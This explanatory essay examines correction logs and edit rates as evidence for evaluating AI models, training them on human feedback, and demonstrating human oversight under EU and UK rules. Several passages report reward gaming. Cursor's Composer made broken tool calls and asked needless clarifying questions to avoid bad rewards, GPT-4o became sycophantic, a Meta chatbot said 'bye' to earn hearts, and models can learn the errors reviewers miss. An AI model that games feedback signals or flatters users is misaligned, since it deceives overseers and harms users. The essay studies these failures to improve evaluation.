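This measure has an advantage over an acceptance rate because it doesn't count a task as a success just because the researcher stayed silent. The September report covers tasks for which the classifier could find a true outcome. But the measure also depends on how often researchers step in. A researcher may interrupt an agent that would have finished anyway, much as a reviewer may edit a correct draft.

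The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. A person supervising four agents has less time to interrupt each of them, and fewer interruptions can raise the rate of unaided success even if the agents haven't improved. Some agents that would have been interrupted unnecessarily now finish alone and count as unaided successes. Agents that need help don't lower the count when they fail without it, because they wouldn't have counted as unaided successes if they had been helped.

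A task that needed intervention can still succeed. In the six months before the September report, researchers had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without intervention on 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes this as failing 75% of them, but some of those tasks may have succeeded after a researcher helped.

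#### Tasks with uncertain outcomes

In September, OpenAI excluded tasks if the classifier was uncertain about the outcome. This is reasonable if those tasks resemble the rest, but they may not. Researchers often use a good result, which leaves evidence of success, but may abandon the session after a poor one.

Excluding tasks with unclear outcomes can make agents appear to improve when they haven't. As an extreme example, suppose agents succeed unaided on 23 of 100 tasks in both March and October. In March, the other 77 clearly don't count as unaided successes, but in October, 50 of the other 77 end without a clear outcome. Excluding those 50 raises October's reported rate to 46% (23 of 50), double March's 23%.

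OpenAI describes the exclusion for its January-to-July figures, and it used an updated method to compare March and October. Anyone publishing such a rate should say how many tasks they excluded, so that readers can work out the lowest and highest possible values. In the October example, the rate would be 23% if all the uncertain tasks failed and 73% if they all succeeded.

#### Changes in what people delegate

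According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Grouping tasks by length doesn't correct for this, because tasks of similar length can differ greatly in difficulty. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, compared with 25% of tasks that involved the serving code.

Suppose there are only two kinds of two-to-four-hour task, and agents always complete 70% of the easier kind and 10% of the harder kind. If 22% of delegated tasks are the easier kind, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and the share of easier tasks rises to 60%, the overall success rate rises to 46%.

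The change in delegation could also hide progress, because people who trust agents more may give them harder work. Some evidence suggests this happened in 2026. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly delegated higher-level and longer tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found a similar trend among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. The share who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold from the start of the year. If tasks also became harder within each length group, agents improved more than the published rates suggest.

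Agents almost certainly improved between March and October, but we can't tell by how much from the published rates. An evaluator who had the success rate for each type of task could separate the effect of better agents from the effect of different tasks by applying October's rates to March's mix of tasks. In the example, suppose agents had improved to 75% on the easier tasks and 25% on the harder ones, while the share of easier tasks rose from 22% to 42%. The overall rate in October would again be 46%. On March's mix it would be 36%, so 13 of the 23 points would come from better agents and the other 10 from different tasks.

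This works only if the categories capture what makes tasks hard. A safer approach is to fix the tasks in advance. Staff at the research group Epoch AI tested models on a collection of tasks they do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague, and the two best models scored 65% on average. Users' habits can't change that score, because users don't choose the tasks. But a fixed collection may gradually stop resembling the work people delegate.

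Companies are also hard to compare because they define their measures differently. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work itself after a person gives it general instructions and keeps an eye on it. The 26% figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The gap between it and the 46% figure for OpenAI therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are more capable.

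### Assigning drafts at random

A hospital that changes models in June and compares May's edits with July's is also comparing different patients, staff and workloads. The hospital can instead have software randomly assign each message to one of the two models for drafting, without telling reviewers which one. With enough messages, both models get a similar mix of easy and difficult cases, careful and hurried reviewers, and busy and quiet days.

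Randomisation also balances influences that logs don't record. *When to Show a Suggestion?* describes an earlier study in which 21 programmers looked back at 1,096 code suggestions and labelled what they had been doing at the time, such as thinking or checking documentation. A model that predicted whether they would accept a suggestion was right 62% of the time without these labels and 84% with them. In a randomised comparison, the evaluator doesn't need the labels, because programmers are equally likely to be deep in thought whichever model makes the next suggestion.

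If reviewers treat both models' drafts alike, the catch rate c and the needless-edit rate n are the same for each model. The edit formula then gives

difference in edit rates = (c − n) × difference in error rates.

As long as c is larger than n, the model with fewer edits is better, but the gap in edit rates is smaller than the gap in error rates. If c is 0.40 and n is 0.05, a difference of five percentage points in the error rate appears as only 1.75 points in the edit rate.

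But reviewers may still read one model's drafts more closely than the other's, because random assignment balances only factors fixed before they see a draft. A randomised trial of models A and B from the earlier example would still make B look better, even though B makes more errors. With 10,000 drafts from each model, the difference would be almost nine times its standard error, so the evaluator would be very confident in the wrong conclusion.

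If evaluators plant the same error in drafts from two models, any difference in how often reviewers catch it must come from the surrounding text.

The evaluator also has to choose whether to randomise drafts or reviewers. If each reviewer sees drafts from both models, personal habits affect both models equally, but frequent errors by one model may keep the reviewer alert to errors by the other. If each reviewer sees drafts from only one model, their attention can settle at its normal level, but the comparison needs many more reviewers. Randomising drafts seems better for finding out which model writes better drafts, while randomising reviewers seems better for predicting how many errors would reach patients after switching models.

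### Checking what happens after approval

Later outcomes, such as reverts and complaints, provide a further check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that people later reverted didn't rise.

The flat revert rate is fairly reassuring, because if reviewers had started approving much worse code, more of it would probably have caused visible trouble. But with twice as many changes, the same revert rate means twice as many reverts. The rate could also stay flat while quality fell if developers with twice as much code to look after noticed fewer problems.

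Revert rates are easier to interpret in a randomised comparison, because the same people look after both models' code. If *v* is the chance that someone notices a missed error and reverts the change, and people revert nothing else, then

revert rate = e(1 − c)v.

The same formula applies to complaints about replies to patients. In the earlier example, 12% of A's drafts and 19% of B's went out with an error. If one in ten of those errors led to a complaint, the complaint rates would be 1.2% and 1.9%. B would then look better than A on edits but worse on complaints, which would be a sign that reviewers weren't reading the two models' drafts equally closely. An 80% chance of detecting that difference in complaints would require about 4,900 drafts from each model.

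A low revert rate doesn't mean that a model writes good code, because the rate also depends on the reviewers. If a model makes many obvious mistakes and reviewers fix them all, nobody has to revert anything. One model's errors may also be harder to notice later than another's, in which case *v* differs between the models, as *c* can.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

An evaluator who wants to compare an old model with a new one could do the following:

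1. Define the cases before the models or users can influence the selection, for example as every patient message that arrives in a four-week period. Keep cases in the count even if a model fails, the software withholds a draft, or the clinician ignores it.
2. Have both models draft a reply to every message. Show the reviewer one of the two at random, without naming the model, and store the other.
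3. Draw a random sample of the messages and have experts answer them without seeing either draft. Have other people use those answers to judge both models' drafts, again without knowing which model wrote which.
4. Plant the same errors in drafts from both models, and include verified clean drafts from each, to estimate c and n for each model.
5. Use each model's own c and n to convert its edit rate into an error rate. If the result differs from the experts' by more than chance would explain, look for errors that reviewers can't see or planted errors that are too easy.
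6. Follow all approved drafts for the same length of time and compare complaints or reverts.
7. Choose the more accurate model on the basis of the experts' sample. Use editing time to decide which model saves reviewers more work, since the more accurate model may not be the one that they find quicker to use.

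## Training a model on corrections

An evaluator who misreads a correction log may choose the wrong model. Training on the same log can make a model worse, because the model learns to repeat errors that reviewers leave uncorrected. The harm depends partly on how the developer turns edits into a training objective.

### Three ways to learn from an edit

An edited draft can serve as an example, a preference or a penalty, and Misra and colleagues give a training objective for each. Let x be the context, y the draft and y′ the text as the user left it. The new model writes a text y with probability π(y | x), and the old model, which wrote the drafts in the log, writes it with probability π₀(y | x).

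*Imitation* treats the final text as a model answer. The developer trains the new model to maximise the average of

log π(y′ | x),

which makes the final texts as likely as possible. In the nausea case, the new model would become more likely to ask about pregnancy.

Users often improve a draft without making it good, and imitation copies whatever faults remain. *Preference learning* assumes only that the final text is better than the draft. Misra and colleagues use a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which maximises the average of

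log σ(β log[π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)] − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]).

Here σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. The expression grows when training raises the probability of the final text by a larger factor than the probability of the draft. The new model would learn to prefer the pregnancy question to the dietary advice, even if another reply would be better than both.

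*Minimising edit cost* uses only how much the user changed. The developer trains a second model to predict the edit cost of any draft, then trains the new model to minimise the average of

predicted edit cost + β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

The second term keeps the new model close to the old one. Without it, training could lead to strange drafts that happen to have a low predicted cost. As a further precaution, the theory uses the highest cost consistent with the log. Calculating that cost is impractical for real language models, so Misra and colleagues analysed this objective but didn't test it.

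### What the theory assumes about users

To compare these objectives, Misra and colleagues need a definition of the ideal model. If c(x, y) is the average edit cost of a draft, the ideal model writes each text with a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × e^(−c(x, y)/β).

It therefore favours texts that the old model was likely to write and that users change little. Under this definition, a text's correctness matters only to the extent that it affects what users edit.

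Misra and colleagues then make two assumptions about users. One is the *balance equation*. For any two texts y and y′,

P(user turns y into y′) / P(user turns y′ into y) = ideal probability of y′ / ideal probability of y.

The assumption is that if the ideal model would write y′ eight times as often as y, users are eight times as likely to change y into y′ as to change y′ into y. This justifies treating edits as ordinary preferences, where the chance of preferring one text depends on the difference between the two texts' scores.

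The other assumption is that users have at least some chance, γ, of turning any draft into the best text. Together, the assumptions imply that if γ is 30%, editing closes at least 30% of the gap between the old model's output and the ideal model's.

The value of γ matters most for imitation, because a model that copies the final texts reproduces whatever gap the users left, and more data doesn't remove it. In theory, preference learning doesn't have this limit, but the log must be varied enough to allow comparisons between the texts that the new model might write.

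The balance equation can still hold when reviewers are inattentive. Suppose that reviewers who read closely turn a wrong draft W into a correct draft G 80% of the time, and turn G into W 10% of the time, a ratio of eight. If they read only half of all drafts, the rates fall to 40% and 5%, but the ratio is still eight.

Problems arise when reviewers read some drafts less closely than others. If W is so polished that they read it closely only 5% of the time, but they still read G closely half the time, they turn W into G 4% of the time and G into W 5% of the time. The balance equation then holds only if the ideal model writes W more often than G.

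The assumption about γ has a similar weakness. If nobody can spot an error in a draft, reviewers have no chance of turning it into the correct text. But the theory defines the best text partly by edit cost, so it can count the incorrect draft as the best one, in which case its assumptions still hold.

### Results with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preference learning on two tasks, summarising articles and writing emails. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, wrote the drafts. A larger model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the user and edited the drafts to fit hidden preferences, such as short bullet points or a question-and-answer style. The preferences depended on the type of article, and the drafting model had to infer them from the edits.

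The training logs contained 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. In half of the experiments, a "strong" user edited for every preference, while in the others a "weak" user edited for a random few of them each time. The final test always used the strong user. The table shows the average edit distance in that test, divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

| Method | Summaries, strong user in training | Summaries, weak user in training | Emails, strong user in training | Emails, weak user in training |
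|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference learning | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives in one model | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation improved the summaries a lot with a strong user but hardly at all with a weak one, as the theory predicts for a low γ. Preference learning did well on emails, but in one setting it produced worse summaries than the old model. Models trained this way tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repetitions before scoring.

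The last row shows the method that Misra and colleagues recommend. It keeps all three trained models and picks one for each new request, usually the one whose drafts have needed the least editing so far, but sometimes one it has used less. It never had the lowest edit distance, but its largest gap from the best method was smaller than any other method's, though only slightly smaller than that of a single model trained on both objectives. This makes it a sensible choice for a developer who doesn't know how thorough the users will be.

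These results are about style, though, and the simulated users never permanently overlooked a preference. Even the weak user picked its preferences at random, so over thousands of drafts it made corrections for all of them. Real reviewers may miss the same type of error every time. The recommended method would make that worse, because it sends more requests to whichever model's drafts people edit least.

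### What happens to errors that reviewers miss

In a hypothetical example, 70% of a model's drafts are correct, 20% contain a visible error and 10% contain a hidden one. Reviewers fix 80% of the visible errors, changing ten words each time, and never notice the hidden ones. On average, they change eight words in a draft with a visible error and none in the rest, so drafts with a hidden error get the same perfect score as correct drafts.

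Suppose a developer minimises edit cost with β = 4 and reaches the ideal model in the formula above. This multiplies the probability of a visible error by e^(−8/4), or about 0.14. The other two probabilities grow in proportion to bring the total back to 100%, so hidden errors become more common.

| | Old model | Imitation | Minimising edit cost | Minimising edit cost, with style edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
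| Correct drafts | 70% | 86% | 85% | 77% |
| Drafts with a visible error | 20% | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| Drafts with a hidden error | 10% | 10% | 12% | 18% |
| Drafts sent with an error | 14% | 11% | 13% | 19% |

The average edit cost falls by 84%, but the share of drafts sent with an error falls only from 14% to 13%.

The last column adds the realistic detail that reviewers also change an average of two words of style in correct drafts, but leave drafts with hidden errors alone because those read more smoothly. Training then discourages correct drafts too. The amount of editing still falls by over a third, but more drafts go out with an error than before training.

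Imitation does better here. Reviewers fixed most of the visible errors, so the final texts in the log are 86% correct. A model that copies them perfectly makes hidden errors as often as the old model did. Imitation has other problems, such as teaching a model to add facts it was never given, as Jeong and colleagues found with clinical notes.

Preference learning gets no information from a hidden error. If the reviewer changes nothing, y and y′ are identical, so the two terms in the objective cancel and the result is log σ(0) for any model. Training then neither rewards nor penalises the draft. Hidden errors can still become more common, because a model that stops making visible errors has to write something else, which may contain a hidden error. Style edits also count against correct drafts, as they do under edit cost.

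A developer who can't tell which accepted drafts reviewers actually read should avoid using edit cost as the reward, because it counts an unread draft as a good one. Preference learning avoids this error, though it also discards the evidence from accepted drafts that reviewers did check.

### Learning from small improvements

Preference learning from edits has an older theoretical basis. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) studied what they called *coactive learning*, in which users respond to a system's output with a slightly better version, such as a translation with a few corrections. The user's version doesn't have to be the best possible one.

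Let U be the usefulness of a text to the user, which the system never observes, and let y* be the best possible text. Shivaswamy and Joachims require that

U(y′) − U(y) ≥ α[U(y*) − U(y)] − ξ.

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the possible improvement that the user makes. The slack, ξ (xi), covers occasions when the user makes less than that or makes the text worse. A weaker version requires the improvement only on average over the user's possible corrections.

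The algorithm scores each text with a weighted sum of its features, such as length or the presence of certain words. After an edit, it raises the weights of features in the user's version and lowers the weights of features in the draft. If the user changes nothing, the weights stay the same.

The *regret* of the system is how far its drafts fall short of the best possible ones. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that after T drafts

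average regret ≤ (total slack)/(αT) + 2R‖w‖/(α√T),

where R limits the size of the features and ‖w‖ is the size of the true weights. If there is no slack, the regret shrinks towards zero as drafts accumulate. They also prove that no algorithm can shrink it faster than 1/√T in general.

The bound distinguishes two kinds of inattention. Suppose each error lowers a draft's usefulness by g, and reviewers have a 40% chance of noticing and fully fixing any error. The average improvement is 0.4g, so the weaker condition holds with α = 0.4 and no slack. The system still learns to avoid these errors, but it needs about six times as many drafts as it would with perfect reviewers to get the same guarantee (1/0.4² = 6.25).

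If nobody ever notices a certain error, the average improvement is zero, so the slack has to be at least αg each time. The bound divides this by α, which gives g, so the guarantee allows the full loss from every such error to continue forever. Consistent blind spots therefore limit what the system can learn, rather than just slowing the learning down as random lapses do.

Shivaswamy and Joachims checked their main assumption with data from the 16 students in the second phase of the Cornell search study. They built a new ranking for each question by moving to the top every result the student had clicked. According to human judges' ratings, the new ranking was better about 60% of the time and worse about 10%. In most of the other cases, the student had clicked only the top result or nothing, so the ranking didn't change. The pattern was similar when the researchers had deliberately reordered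 Google's results.

In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (2024), Tucker, Brantley and colleagues extended the theory to language models and trained them with DPO. They simulated users with a second, "expert" model. In one version, the expert supplied a text only slightly better than the draft, and in another it rewrote just the last few tokens. The models improved in both cases.

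When the expert couldn't improve a draft, the researchers usually did not update the model. In a harder test, they counted the expert's version as better even when it was worse. Late in training, over 35% of the preferences were wrong on a summarising task and over 45% were wrong on a task of answering users helpfully. GPT-4 still rated the trained model's summaries better than the original model's 67% of the time, the same rate as without the false preferences.

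This robustness is encouraging if reviewers are only occasionally careless, but the false preferences were fairly harmless. The simulated user picked the best of the available texts that were worse than the draft, so many of the differences were probably small. Reviewers who consistently prefer fluent mistakes to awkward but correct sentences would push the model toward such mistakes, and more data would strengthen the effect.

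### Cursor's training on live users

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Jackson and colleagues explain that in each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. If automated tests show no serious decline, it releases the new version. It can repeat the cycle as often as every five hours.

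Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a live test, with these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The improvement seems real but modest, and Cursor doesn't give the underlying rates. Some of the drop in complaints may be due to faster answers. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure than whether the user accepted it, because the user has had time to run the code. But an edit with an unnoticed security flaw also stays in the code and counts as a success.

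Follow-up messages are a noisy signal too. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in ordinary chatbot conversations and trained models on it. Using the content of users' objections, such as a request for clarification, helped on a test with short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

In this training, Composer learned the two tricks described earlier for avoiding bad rewards, which were making broken tool calls and asking clarifying questions. The questions were the subtler problem, since clarifying an ambiguous request is often right. But the reward never pushed the model back towards editing, and Jackson and colleagues say the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they hadn't changed the reward.

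Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live users gives a model more to exploit, including flaws in how the company collects and processes the data, but they argue that such tricks are harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a simulated task gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will complain, which alerts the company to the problem.

This argument works well for failures that users notice. A programmer can see that an agent keeps asking questions instead of writing code, but may not see that it has handled a rare case incorrectly, and then there is no complaint to learn from. The reward from users' reactions didn't correct even the visible failure, which Cursor noticed by monitoring how often Composer edited code.

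Longer tasks may improve the feedback. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for several hours before the user returns to judge a complete result. A finished program is easier to test than a single edit, but it contains more code, so users may read less of it.

### ChatGPT and user ratings

OpenAI had a more public failure with user feedback. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

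OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because the update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, nobody can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

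OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the sycophantic update. Automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. Those reactions weren't an independent check, because the model had been trained partly to please users.

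Training on human approval can raise approval more than it raises correctness.

Edits should be less vulnerable to flattery than ratings, because someone who edits a draft usually needs to use it. But a developer who counts every unedited draft as a success may reward the model for drafts that the person never read.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that users come to regret, but it won't help with errors they never discover.

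### When a model adapts to its reviewers

The affine correction repairs an estimate of the error rate, but applying it to the reward does not change the model's incentives if the catch rate c and the needless-edit rate n are the same for all drafts. The corrected penalty for a draft is (chance of an edit − n)/(c − n), so the draft with the lowest chance of an edit still has the lowest penalty.

Reweighting edits can help where catch rates differ in a known way. In the earlier example, reviewers caught 56% of errors in opening paragraphs and 24% in closing ones. A model trained on raw edits would be penalized less than half as much, on average, for an error at the end, so training would do less to improve endings. Dividing the penalty for each correction by the catch rate for its position removes that difference. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) develops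 a related method for learning from users' reactions when users react to only some outputs and a missing reaction isn't a clear sign of dislike. Weighting can't help with types of error that never get a reaction.

The catch rate also becomes outdated during training. In the invented example with hidden errors, reviewers caught 16 of the old model's 30 errors per 100 drafts, so c was 53%. After the developer minimises edit cost, without style edits, reviewers correct 2.6% of drafts. Dividing 2.6% by the old catch rate gives an error rate of about 5%, but the true rate is about 15%. The catch rate has fallen to 17% because most of the remaining errors are hidden.

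The reviewers in this example are as careful as before. If the evaluator planted the old model's errors again, the reviewers would still catch 53% of them, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the old rate still applied. Any new model can make a different mix of errors, but training on reviewers' reactions pushes the mix towards errors they miss.

Fresh logs solve only part of this problem. Jackson and colleagues explain that their training method for Cursor's Tab needs suggestions from the current model, because they can't properly calculate the effect of a change from an older model's suggestions. They therefore release each new version to users and collect new data within about two hours. This keeps the data up to date, but new logs contain no more information about hidden errors than old ones.

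*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of a signal that changed its meaning. Researchers at Meta trained a model to predict which chatbot messages users would mark with a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't trained to earn hearts, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of live tests. Someone could reasonably have concluded that the predictor measured quality reliably.

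The researchers then used the predictor as a reward. In the old data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users often gave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. Once the model was rewarded for saying "bye", the word was no longer a reliable sign that a conversation had gone well. The most strongly trained chatbot said it in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, and sometimes tried to end conversations for no reason. Hearts rose by 28%, but the chatbot's score on a separate measure of helpfulness fell by 16%.

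### Safeguards

The most important safeguard is a check that is never used in the reward, such as comparing the new model's output with answers from experts who haven't seen any draft. The developer shouldn't train on these cases or the resulting judgements. If the edit rate falls but the experts find as many errors as before, the model is probably learning what reviewers overlook, and the developer should stop training and return to an earlier version.

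Such a check can become less reliable even if nobody trains on it. A company that releases a version every five hours produces about 34 a week. If every version has a true error rate of 15% and experts check 400 drafts from each, the best-looking version would appear to have an error rate of around 11% by luck alone. If the company kept choosing versions this way, it would gradually select for errors the experts miss. It should confirm the final choice on new cases, and checking one version a week thoroughly is probably better than checking every version superficially.

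Developers can also leave unedited drafts out of the reward unless there is evidence that someone read them. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 online workers and used webcams to track where they looked while reading chatbot answers. With these signals, a model that predicts people's preferences was 64% accurate, up from 55%. Similar data could show which paragraphs a reviewer skipped. However, few hospitals would want to track their clinicians by webcam, and a reviewer can look at an error without recognising it.

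The reward can also come from a source other than users. For the Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next edit, GitHub uses a large reasoning model to grade suggestions during training and looks at acceptance rates only when it compares versions on live users. The grader misses some problems too, but they may differ from the ones users miss, so the live comparison can reveal some of them.

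If users' reactions are part of the reward, giving them less weight limits the damage. When Han and colleagues reduced the weight on hearts by two thirds, hearts rose by only 9.7%, but helpfulness fell by 4% instead of 16%. When a model is trained to minimise edit cost, a larger β has a similar effect because it keeps the new model closer to the old one. Developers can't learn from either setting which errors have become more common.

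It also helps to monitor behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers training in simulated sessions, describes a model that began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal. Cursor watches for such habits during training and sometimes adds rewards to discourage them. It separately tests whether the model edits code when the user has only asked a question, and how it handles interruptions. For a model that drafts patient messages, a hospital could track how often drafts ask a question, express uncertainty or recommend seeing a doctor. A sudden fall in any of these would justify a closer look, even if clinicians were editing less.

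Finally, someone must be able to stop a release based on the results of these checks. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the live tests look good.

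## Using correction rates as evidence of human oversight

Organisations also use correction logs to reassure regulators, courts and customers that people check the AI's drafts. But a low correction rate can come from a good model with careful reviewers or from a bad model with inattentive ones.

### Two offices with the same log

Suppose two offices each review 4,000 AI-drafted letters a month and correct 120 of them, or 3%. To keep the example simple, assume every edit is necessary.

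| | Careful office | Careless office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 150 (3.75%) | 1,200 (30%) |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |
| Drafts corrected | 120 (3%) | 120 (3%) |
| Letters sent with an error | 30 | 1,080 |

The careless office sends out 36 times as many letters with errors, but the two offices have the same correction rate. If every correction fixes an error, a correction rate of 3% means that the share of drafts with errors could be anywhere from 3%, if reviewers catch everything, to 100%, if they catch about one in 33. Logging corrections for another year wouldn't narrow this range. Planting 20 errors in each office's drafts probably would, since the careful reviewers would catch about 16 and the careless ones about two.

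Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. If the careful office buys a model that makes half as many errors and the office's reviewers still catch 80% of them, the correction rate falls to 1.5%. A regulator might wrongly conclude that oversight had weakened.

### Rare, serious errors

Human review matters most for errors that could do great harm, such as a reply that overlooks signs of a blood clot. These errors may be so rare that a log contains no corrections of them.

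Let q be the probability that a draft contains a serious error and the reviewer catches it. The probability that reviewers catch no serious errors in N drafts is (1 − q)^N, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/N. If reviewers have caught none in N drafts, we can therefore be 95% confident that q is below 3/N, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

This is a limit on the errors that reviewers catch. Since q is the catch rate c multiplied by the error rate e, the limit on the errors that actually occur is

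e < 3/(Nc).

With 3,000 reviews, 3/N is 0.1%. If reviewers catch 13.6% of serious errors, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 0.74%, or 22 of the 3,000 drafts. The 13.6% is an illustrative figure from Anthropic's test of people approving an agent's commands, and the catch rate for letters or medical replies could be very different.

| Catch rate | Limit on serious errors after 3,000 reviews with no catch | Reviews with no catch needed for a limit of 0.1% |
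|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 80% | 0.13% | 3,750 |
| 13.6% | 0.74% | about 22,000 |
| 5% | 2.0% | 60,000 |

An organisation has to estimate its catch rate, which adds uncertainty. If its reviewers caught eight of 20 planted errors, the estimate would be 40%, but the true rate could easily be as low as 19%. After 3,000 reviews, the limit would be 0.25% with a catch rate of 40% and 0.52% with a catch rate of 19%. Using the lower catch rate seems sensible, especially as people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If reviewers can't spot a certain type of error at all, their catch rate for it is zero and the log sets no limit on how often it occurs.

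If the reviewers had caught one serious error in the 3,000 drafts, the limit on q would rise from 0.1% to about 0.16%. This would make the model look slightly worse, but the correction would be the best evidence in the log that reviewers can stop a serious error.

### What EU rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

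The article doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors these people catch. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since the physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse with flawed advice despite their training. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce and that its focus on providers neglects other causes of the bias, including the context in which people use the system. For example, a software company can't control how many cases a hospital gives each clinician.

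Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. If both people recorded their decisions independently, the organisation could see how often one rejected a match that the other had accepted. That would give it some information about missed errors, but Article 14 doesn't require the comparison.

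None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an amendment that postponed them and entered into force on 27 July. The duties will now apply to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among these uses.

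Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects if they are based solely on automated processing. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining automated decision-making* that, under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a token review doesn't exempt a decision from this rule. If a bank's staff approve every refusal a scoring model recommends, the refusals may still count as automated. A correction rate near zero could therefore become evidence against the bank, even if its staff had read every file and found the model to be right.

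### What the UK regulator asks for

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) drafted guidance on the new rules. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions in September 2026, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

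The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), says a reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the outcome, all before the decision takes effect. This applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved. The draft sets no minimum for corrections or errors caught.

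Earlier guidance, in the ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, deals more directly with correction logs. It describes a key part of monitoring risk as counting how often reviewers accept or reject the AI's output and analysing why. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. Under this approach, the careful office could defend accepting 97% of its drafts if it had separate evidence that its reviewers genuinely assessed them.

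In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI and why. It also asks for target accuracy rates, but these apply to the AI's output. The nearest it comes to a catch rate is optional "mystery shopping", in which testers give reviewers deliberately misleading information.

The ICO's investigation of hiring tools shows why one overall correction rate can mislead. Most of the employers it contacted believed their managers were meaningfully involved, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green, and the manager looks closely at the green ones but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated.

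Suppose such a tool rates 400 candidates green and 600 red, and managers overturn 40 of the green ratings but none of the red ones. The managers never overruled a rejection, but the overall correction rate of 4% might still look like evidence of oversight. Readers would need a separate rate for each colour to notice the problem.

### Keeping the first draft of a police report

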